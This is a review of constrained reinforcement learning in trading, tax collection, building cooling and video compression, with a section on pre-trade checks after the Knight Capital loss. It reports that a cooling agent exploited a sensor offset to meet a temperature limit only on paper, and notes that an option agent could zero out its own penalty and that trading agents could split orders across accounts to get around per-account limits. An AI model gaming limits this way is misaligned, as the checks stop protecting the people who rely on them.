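Market makers lose money if the price moves against the stock they have accumulated. A common model subtracts a penalty of φq² per unit of time from the profit, where q is the inventory and φ is the penalty weight. Firms usually choose φ by hand. In *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework*, Feys (2026) proves that under five axioms of rational preference, φ must equal γσ²/2, where γ is the market maker's aversion to risk and σ is the volatility of the price. If γ is 0.01 and the price typically moves by $2 a day, φ is 0.02, so the penalty for holding 100 shares for a day is 0.02 × 100², or $200. If volatility doubles, the penalty for the same inventory should rise to $800. A fixed φ would therefore penalize inventory too little when volatility is high and too much when it is low.

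This penalizes inventory rather than capping it. Feys also shows that a market maker who accepts the axioms judges strategies only by final wealth. That rules out any aversion to drawdown during the day, as well as CVaR recomputed at each moment as an objective, which is not time consistent. A firm with a drawdown limit has to reject one of the premises, probably the one that a sure extra dollar always adds exactly one dollar of value. A trader one dollar away from the limit would value that dollar more highly.

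*No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (Maran, Restelli and Stradi, 2026) puts a real limit on inventory. In each of T rounds, a buyer and a seller arrive, each with a private value between 0 and 1 for one unit. The market maker posts a bid and an ask without knowing these values. It may sell units it doesn't yet own, but its inventory, positive or negative, must stay within a bound in every round and be zero at the end. Early trades therefore restrict later ones, since a market maker already at the upper bound can't add another unit.

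The researchers measure regret as the revenue lost compared with the best fixed pair of prices, chosen with knowledge of how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed. If the market maker learns only whether each trade happened, their algorithm keeps both regret and inventory to the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds. If the market maker also sees the values of customers who refuse to trade, as it might from their orders in a public order book, both fall to the order of √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 464 and 100.

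A tighter inventory bound costs revenue even when the market maker knows all the odds. Maran and colleagues prove that if the bound grows no faster than T^β, with β below one half, regret must be at least of the order of T^(1−β). For 10,000 rounds, a bound of about 10 units means losing revenue on the order of 1,000. If the best prices make the inventory equally likely to rise or fall by one unit in each round, chance alone will typically move it about 100 units away from zero after 10,000 rounds. To keep it within 10, the market maker has to abandon those prices repeatedly.

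The benchmark has an easier task because its purchases and sales need to balance only on average. The market maker loses revenue relative to it because its own limit must hold in every round. Even if the market maker knows the odds, it needs a policy that responds to its inventory. The proofs cover a simple market, where each round's customers are independent of the previous round's and nobody trades on news that the market maker hasn't heard.

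### Options and prices that contradict each other

An option market maker quotes many related prices at once, and these can be inconsistent. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. Suppose the market maker quotes 5 for a one-month call and 4 for a two-month call with the same strike. On a share that pays no dividend, the longer option should never be worth less, so a customer can sell the first to the market maker, buy the second from it, and keep 1 with practically no risk. Or suppose calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 12, 8 and 2. A customer who buys one call at each of the 90 and 110 strikes and sells two at the 100 strike receives 2 immediately and can't lose money later. Traders call the first case calendar arbitrage and the second butterfly arbitrage.

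Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces*, writes the market maker's problem as a constrained MDP. The agent sets the gap between bid and ask, decides how much of its risk to hedge, and adjusts the formula that generates its option prices. One budget limits the expected total of arbitrage violations and another limits abrupt differences between maturities. Training replaces these budgets with penalties in the reward. Tail losses have no cap, but the reward also includes a penalty for a weighted CVaR of the losses. The agent chooses part of the penalty weight itself, so it would gain by setting its penalty to zero unless something in the training prevents it.

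In simulated trading days, calendar violations were numerically zero, butterfly violations were as low as the computer could measure, and the agent made an adjusted profit in most parts of the day. Those low counts are little evidence of the budget's effect, because Zhang restricts the pricing formula to settings meant to rule out butterfly arbitrage. When a limit can be built into the formula, as here, there is less need for an agent to learn it. The study did not test the agent on real market data.

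### A filter on drawdown

In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) put a drawdown limit on a trading agent, BRaG, and backtested it on past prices. BRaG trades thirty shares in each of four markets once a day. It first learned to imitate a blend of five trading strategies on prices from 2010 to 2020, then trained for profit on prices from 2021 to 2023. The backtest used prices from January 2024 to September 2025.

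A control barrier function checks every trade in both training and the test. The margin is the drawdown limit minus the current drawdown, and the function requires tomorrow's forecast margin to be at least nine-tenths of today's. Suppose the limit is 20%, the peak was 100 and the portfolio is now worth 90. The margin is 10 points, so tomorrow's forecast value must be at least 89. The forecast assumes that every share will do one standard deviation worse than its average over the last 20 days. If that means a fall of 1.5%, the agent may hold at most about 67 in shares. If the policy's trade would exceed that, the filter replaces it with the closest trade that passes.

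For a given forecast, this cap is a fixed multiple of the surplus above the floor, here 6.7 times. It has the same form as Grossman and Zhou's rule. The filter applies it as an upper limit, and the learned policy chooses how much to hold within that limit.

The filter checks the limit only against its forecast, and if returns follow a bell curve, a share does worse than the forecast about one day in six. The filter can also run out of permissible trades once the drawdown is over the limit. At a drawdown of 25%, for example, the margin is −5 points, and the formula requires a forecast margin of at least −4.5. Selling everything would leave the margin at −5, because cash earns nothing in this model.

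Even so, removing the filter raised BRaG's maximum drawdown on the Dow from 18.0% to 25.9%, while its return barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.0%. The comparison with other strategies is less favourable. The table gives each strategy's return over the test, followed by its maximum drawdown.

| Market | Buying and holding | Mean-variance | Ordinary learning agent (PPO) | BRaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
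| US (Dow) | 31%; 15.9% | 20%; 10.7% | 36%; 16.2% | 54%; 18.0% |
| UK (FTSE) | 9%; 17.3% | 24%; 9.4% | 32%; 13.5% | 64%; 11.4% |
| India (Sensex) | 16%; 15.9% | 11%; 17.7% | 21%; 15.4% | 34%; 15.2% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 51%; 33.8% | 25%; 12.0% | 66%; 26.5% | 107%; 28.4% |

BRaG earned the most in all four markets, but on the Dow its drawdown was larger than that of an investor who held the shares. Mean-variance optimisation, Markowitz's approach, had smaller drawdowns than BRaG in three of the four markets, but much lower returns. An investor could reduce BRaG's drawdown by keeping some money in cash, so these figures don't show which method suits a cautious investor.

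The figures also don't show that the filter kept drawdown within its limit. Orra and colleagues list the filter's other settings but not the drawdown limit used in the main tests. In a separate experiment on the Dow, they tried limits from 5% to 20%. The 28.4% drawdown in Taiwan is above that range, so either the limit there was looser or the filter failed to enforce it.

### A price on drawdown

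Duong and Huynh penalize their agent, PPO-HRAP, whenever its drawdown grows, rather than capping the drawdown. The penalty rises with the VIX, an index of the volatility option traders expect. They trained the agent on prices from 2010 to 2017. In the test on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, it returned 27.6% from 2020 to 2022 with a maximum drawdown of 18.5%. Holding the fund returned 17.6% with a drawdown of 34.1%.

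The penalty probably explains little of that improvement. With the paper's settings, a 2% fall from the peak counts about as much as a 2.1% fall would without the penalty, or 2.2% when the VIX is two standard deviations above its average. A handwritten rule has far more influence. It sets a target from recent price trends and the VIX, between 100% in the fund and a bet of 80% against it, and the final position is 60% target and 40% learned policy. If the policy wants to invest everything during what the rule classes as a crisis, the result is

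0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × (−80%) = −8%

a small bet that the fund will fall. The comparison doesn't include the rule on its own, so it can't show whether the agent needed to learn anything.

It is also weak evidence of how well drawdown penalties work in general. An agent with a plain drawdown penalty had a maximum drawdown of 9.5% in the main run but averaged 35.5% over five runs with different random seeds. An agent trained only for profit had a maximum drawdown of 34.1% in the main run but averaged 4.7% over the five. The choice of seed can't explain this second difference, because the main run's seed is one of the five, and five drawdowns averaging 4.7% add up to only 23.5%. Either something else changed between the experiments, or the same seed produced very different agents.

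PPO-HRAP was stable, with an average drawdown of 18.8% over the five seeds. But the profit-only agent, which had no drawdown penalty, had a far lower average drawdown, with a return of 19.8% compared with PPO-HRAP's 27.3%. Duong and Huynh accept that their method doesn't do best on every measure of risk.

### What past prices can't show

In a backtest, the agent's orders never move the price. Both BRaG and PPO-HRAP pay a fee of 0.1% and can trade any amount at the recorded price. This is a reasonable approximation for BRaG's starting capital of 1,000,000 in shares of very large companies, but not for a fund a thousand times bigger. BRaG also trades at the closing price it used to make its decision, whereas a real trader has to place the order before knowing the close.

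Drawdown limits make the omission worse, because they force sales when prices are already falling. Suppose ten large funds own the same share and each has to sell as its drawdown grows. The first fund's sales push the price down, which increases the drawdown of the other nine, so they sell too. Each fund's backtest would still show its limit working, because recorded prices don't respond to simulated sales.

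A backtest also covers only the crises in its data. The data in both studies start in 2010, after the 2008 crash. If a severe crash comes once in 20 years on average, a 21-month test has only about an 8% chance of including one. A limit on rare losses is especially hard to check, because the worst 1% of the roughly 440 trading days in BRaG's test is only about four days.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates of CVaR become unstable as the share of cases they cover shrinks. Their method instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of a large loss given only the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

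P(loss ≥ limit) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (limit − μ)²)

With an average loss of zero, a standard deviation of 5% and a limit of 20%, the chance of a loss reaching the limit is at most 25 / (25 + 400), or 5.9%. If losses followed a bell curve, it would be about 0.003%, so an agent that relies on the inequality may take much less risk than it could. The estimate has the advantage of using all the data, not just a few bad days. But if the past prices don't include a crash, the standard deviation will also be too small.

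Another difficulty is selection, because researchers try many strategies and settings, and readers mostly see the ones that worked. A common measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by its standard deviation. Over 21 months, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill typically differs from zero by about 0.76 by chance. The best of 100 such independent strategies would have a ratio of about 1.9 on average, which is higher than BRaG's in any of the four markets.

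BRaG did well in four markets, with settings that Orra and colleagues had chosen on separate data. This is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky, but stock markets often rise and fall together, and a single test period can't rule out luck. The choice of shares may also have helped. The study uses a fixed list of thirty companies for each market, and any list drawn up late in the period would favour companies whose shares had already done well.

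Model markets avoid some of these problems. A program can generate a million years of prices with as many crashes as the researcher wants, but only the kinds of crashes that the model's equations can produce.

### Losses for other people

All these limits protect the trader's own capital. None of the studies measures losses to anyone else, and some of the limits could shift losses to other people. When a market maker reaches its inventory bound, it has to offer sellers a worse price or stop buying, perhaps just when many of them need to sell. A fund that sells shares to stay within its drawdown limit passes the risk to the buyer and lowers the value of pensions that hold the same shares. In the model of Maran and colleagues, the market maker's revenue is what its customers pay it, so an algorithm with lower regret may simply charge them more.

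An engineer could add a separate cost for some of this. For a market maker, the cost could be the number of minutes in a day when it refuses to buy or refuses to sell, which is easy to count in a simulator or a live system. For a fund selling a large position, it could be how far the fund's orders push down the price that other sellers receive. A backtest can't measure this, because the fund's simulated orders don't change the past prices it uses.

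## Deployed systems: tax collection, cooling, video compression and order limits

In December 2009, New York State began using constrained reinforcement learning to collect overdue taxes, which bring in more than $1 billion a year. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville et al., 2010) describes the system, which the state's tax department built with IBM. The state of each case consists of about 200 facts about the taxpayer, such as the size of the debt and last year's payments. The system can recommend a letter, a phone call, a visit, a transfer to another office or no action. It can also recommend a warrant, which is a legal claim on the taxpayer's assets, or a levy, which makes a bank or other third party hand over money. The reward is the amount collected.

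The law allows a levy only after a warrant. A warrant often brings in no money at first, so a program that counted only immediate revenue would undervalue it. Its value also depends on whether staff will have time for the levy. The department estimates that 5,000 warrants take 50 hours of work and 5,000 levies take 450, and that the call centre has 225 staff-hours a day.

### Staff hours and legal rules

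The tax department has a fixed number of staff-hours each day, so its limits must hold every day, not just over a whole episode. About 300 legal and business rules first remove the actions that a case doesn't allow, such as a letter to an invalid address. The system then groups similar taxpayers and solves a linear programme that divides the available actions among the groups. The solution must fit the staff-hours of each office and daily caps such as 2,000 phone calls and 5,000 levies.

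A one-shot optimisation therefore enforces the limits, maximising values that the program has learned. In each training round, the program estimates what an action will bring in over the long run if the same limits apply to later actions.

The limits can lead the system to treat similar people differently. In one group of 1,625 cases, it sends 201 to a district office and takes no action on the rest. Abe and colleagues define the policy as a random choice in these proportions, so each case has about a 12% chance of being sent to the office.

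They also tested the method on old marketing records from a charity and a department store, with limits they made up. Two versions used reinforcement learning. One took account of the limits during learning, and the other applied them only when it allocated actions. Both did better than constrained optimisation without reinforcement learning, and the version that learned with the limits did best. On the charity data, it beat the other version by about 4% of what the charity's original policy earned.

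This is a rare direct test of whether sequential decisions need more than one-shot optimisation, and the results suggest that they do. However, the researchers estimated how the new policies would perform by reweighting old results, not by mailing real customers. If the original policy sent a letter 20% of the time and the new one would send it 40% of the time, each recorded response to a letter counts double. Such estimates can be unreliable when the two policies differ a lot.

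### The first year of tax collection

*Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports that revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8.2%, from 2009 to 2010. Revenue usually rose by 2% to 4% a year, so the paper attributes $40 to $50 million of the increase to the system. The department also issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%.

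The researchers had expected a smaller increase, because 2009 had been an unusually good year and the department was short of staff in 2010. But they compared only one year with the year before, and most of them worked for the tax department or IBM. Assigning cases at random to the old rules or the new system would have been a stronger test.

The limits cover staff time and what the law permits. The cap on levies also restricts harm to debtors, but the system has no budget for hardship, such as a limit on the number of people left unable to pay their rent. It issued fewer levies because that brought in more money. If more levies had brought in more money, it could have issued more, up to the caps and the limits on staff time.

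### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an agent called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier. Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It received more reward when the plant used less energy.

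The cooling agent can guarantee that it meets the 59 limits on its settings because it chooses only from combinations that satisfy them. Another 24 limits apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water sent to the building, and the agent can only predict whether those will be met.

At each step, the program generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest reading of each sensor that has a limit over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, the program adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discards the combination if the result is over the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). If the predictions average 44.7°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the result is 45.2°F and the combination fails. Among the combinations that pass, the program usually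 picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tries a promising one whose predictions are less certain.

The building's old rule-based controller takes over if no combination passes or if the agent breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance. People can also switch the agent off at any time. Luo and colleagues considered penalising violations instead, but found it very hard to get specific values for the penalties.

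At each site, the agent and the old controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This method gives much better evidence than comparing one year with the next. The agent used 9% less energy than the old controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed complex. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the agent has less choice.

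The agent stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. During the trials, the researchers and Trane relaxed some limits that conflicted with one another or ruled out sensible actions. The number of recorded violations therefore depends partly on how well people set the limits.

Enforcing a limit also depends on accurate sensors. In one cooling system, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the 45°F limit applied to. The agent learned that it could save energy by setting a chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. This was harmless as long as the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the agent would have learned to deliver water that was too warm.

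The limits on sensor readings protect comfort and equipment, so the harm they cover is mild. A filter enforces these limits, but it relies on learned predictions. The old controller serves as a backup. No budget limits total violations over a day or a season.

The agent also looks only 15 minutes ahead, so it does less long-term planning than the label "reinforcement learning" might suggest. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the researchers wrote separate rules for how many chillers should run. They also didn't let the agent control the order in which chillers take turns, which matters over several weeks. The learned part is therefore close to model predictive control with a learned model.

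*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials in the two buildings as reinforcement learning, but describes them as live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count the cooling of Google's data centres, on which Luo and colleagues based their algorithm, unless a public primary source shows that the controller is more than predictive control.

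### Bits in a video

In video compression, the limit is on the number of bits. For every frame, the encoder needs a number from 0 to 255 that determines how coarsely it stores the picture. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more bits. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose these numbers, using an algorithm that DeepMind had developed for games such as chess and Go.

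A limit of 512 kilobits per second gives a five-second clip a budget of 2,560 kilobits. If the encoder uses too much of this on a still opening, it won't have enough left for a fast ending, so the agent is given the share of the budget used so far as an input. In one clip with a late change of scene, the standard encoder, libvpx, ran out of bits and encoded the last few frames at poor quality. The agent had saved enough bits over the first 140 frames to encode those last frames at reasonable quality.

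The researchers first tried a Lagrange multiplier, which worked poorly. A penalty per bit that lets an interview use its whole bit budget may put a football match over the same budget, so each combination of clip and limit would need its own multiplier. Even after several rounds of tuning, the agent trained this way exceeded the limit in 26% of cases, nearly always by more than 5%, and came within 5% of the limit in fewer than 1% of cases.

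They then made the agent compete with its own past results, so that nobody had to choose how much weight to give bits against picture quality. For each combination of clip and limit, the program keeps a running average of picture quality and of the amount over the limit. If either the new attempt or the average is over the limit, the agent gets a reward of 1 for going over by less than the average and −1 for going over by more. If both are within the limit, it gets 1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse.

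The researchers tested this agent on 3,062 clips at nine limits each. It exceeded the limit in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx, and exceeded it by more than 5% in 2% of cases, compared with 6% for libvpx. At the same picture quality, its files were 4.7% smaller. A variant whose reward also favored smaller files saved 6.3%. These savings are based on measuring quality by the average error in the pixels. With VMAF, which is meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings were only 0.5% and 1.9%.

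Only training enforced this limit, since no filter stopped the agent from using too many bits. A small overshoot is acceptable here because it wastes only a little storage.

DeepMind (2022) reported that YouTube had begun using the system on part of its live traffic and that it reduced the bitrate by 4% on average. That figure does not measure how often videos exceeded their limits.

Libvpx analyses the whole clip before it starts to encode, so little new information arrives during encoding. A program could in principle search for the best numbers for the whole clip at once, but the choice for one frame affects others in ways that are hard to express as equations, and every attempt means encoding the clip again. Learning mainly saves computation here, because the agent encoded 400 million frames during training and could then choose the numbers for a new clip without any search.

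### Missing comparisons

The three systems show that an agent can be useful outside the laboratory while working under explicit limits. But none of the teams ran the same agent in the field without its limits, so nobody knows how much harm or overspending the limits prevented. The cooling trials compared the agent with an older controller, which measures the benefit of the whole system. Few building managers would agree to a trial without temperature limits, so researchers will probably have to keep relying on simulation for such comparisons.

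The limits also apply to hours, degrees and bits, which people can measure directly, unlike the harm in a chatbot's replies. The success of these systems is therefore weak evidence that a developer could control a widely used language model in the same way.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

A limit can also work entirely outside the agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled a case against the broker Knight Capital, sets out the main requirements. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders before they enter the market, along with orders that would exceed preset credit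 or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them.

The SEC found that a software error at Knight had very large consequences, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg.

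Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter originally stopped it once the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

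In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

The trades accumulated in a Knight account with a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At a steady rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic check would have stopped the orders almost at once. Staff watched a monitoring program that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

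### Outside the agent or inside its training

Knight's server ran ordinary software, so the case is not evidence about learning agents. But a budget learned in training would not have prevented the loss. A trading agent could have kept to its budget and sent 212 sensible orders, and the faulty server would still have turned them into millions. An external check works whatever the agent has learned, and it can catch errors in the software between the agent and the market if it is the last step before the exchange. Most of Knight's checks against erroneous orders came before the faulty server.

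An external check can also make things worse when the agent doesn't plan for it. Suppose a bank's hedging agent may buy up to $10 million of shares a day, and it has spent $9.8 million on small adjustments by noon. In the afternoon, the bank takes on a large new risk, and the agent needs to buy another $1 million to offset it. The check rejects the order, so the bank stays within its trading limit but is left with the risk. If the agent had trained with its remaining allowance as an input, it could have skipped some of the morning's less important trades.

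Training an agent under a limit can also teach it to get around that limit. If the limit applied to each account separately, an agent with two accounts could earn more by splitting its trades between them, and the check would never stop it. The rule prevents this by requiring a threshold across the whole firm.

A firm can combine the two kinds of limit. If the bank's agent learns to stay below $9 million a day and the external check stops orders at $10 million, the check should rarely need to reject an order. A sudden increase in rejected orders would then be a sign that something has gone wrong with the agent or the software around it.
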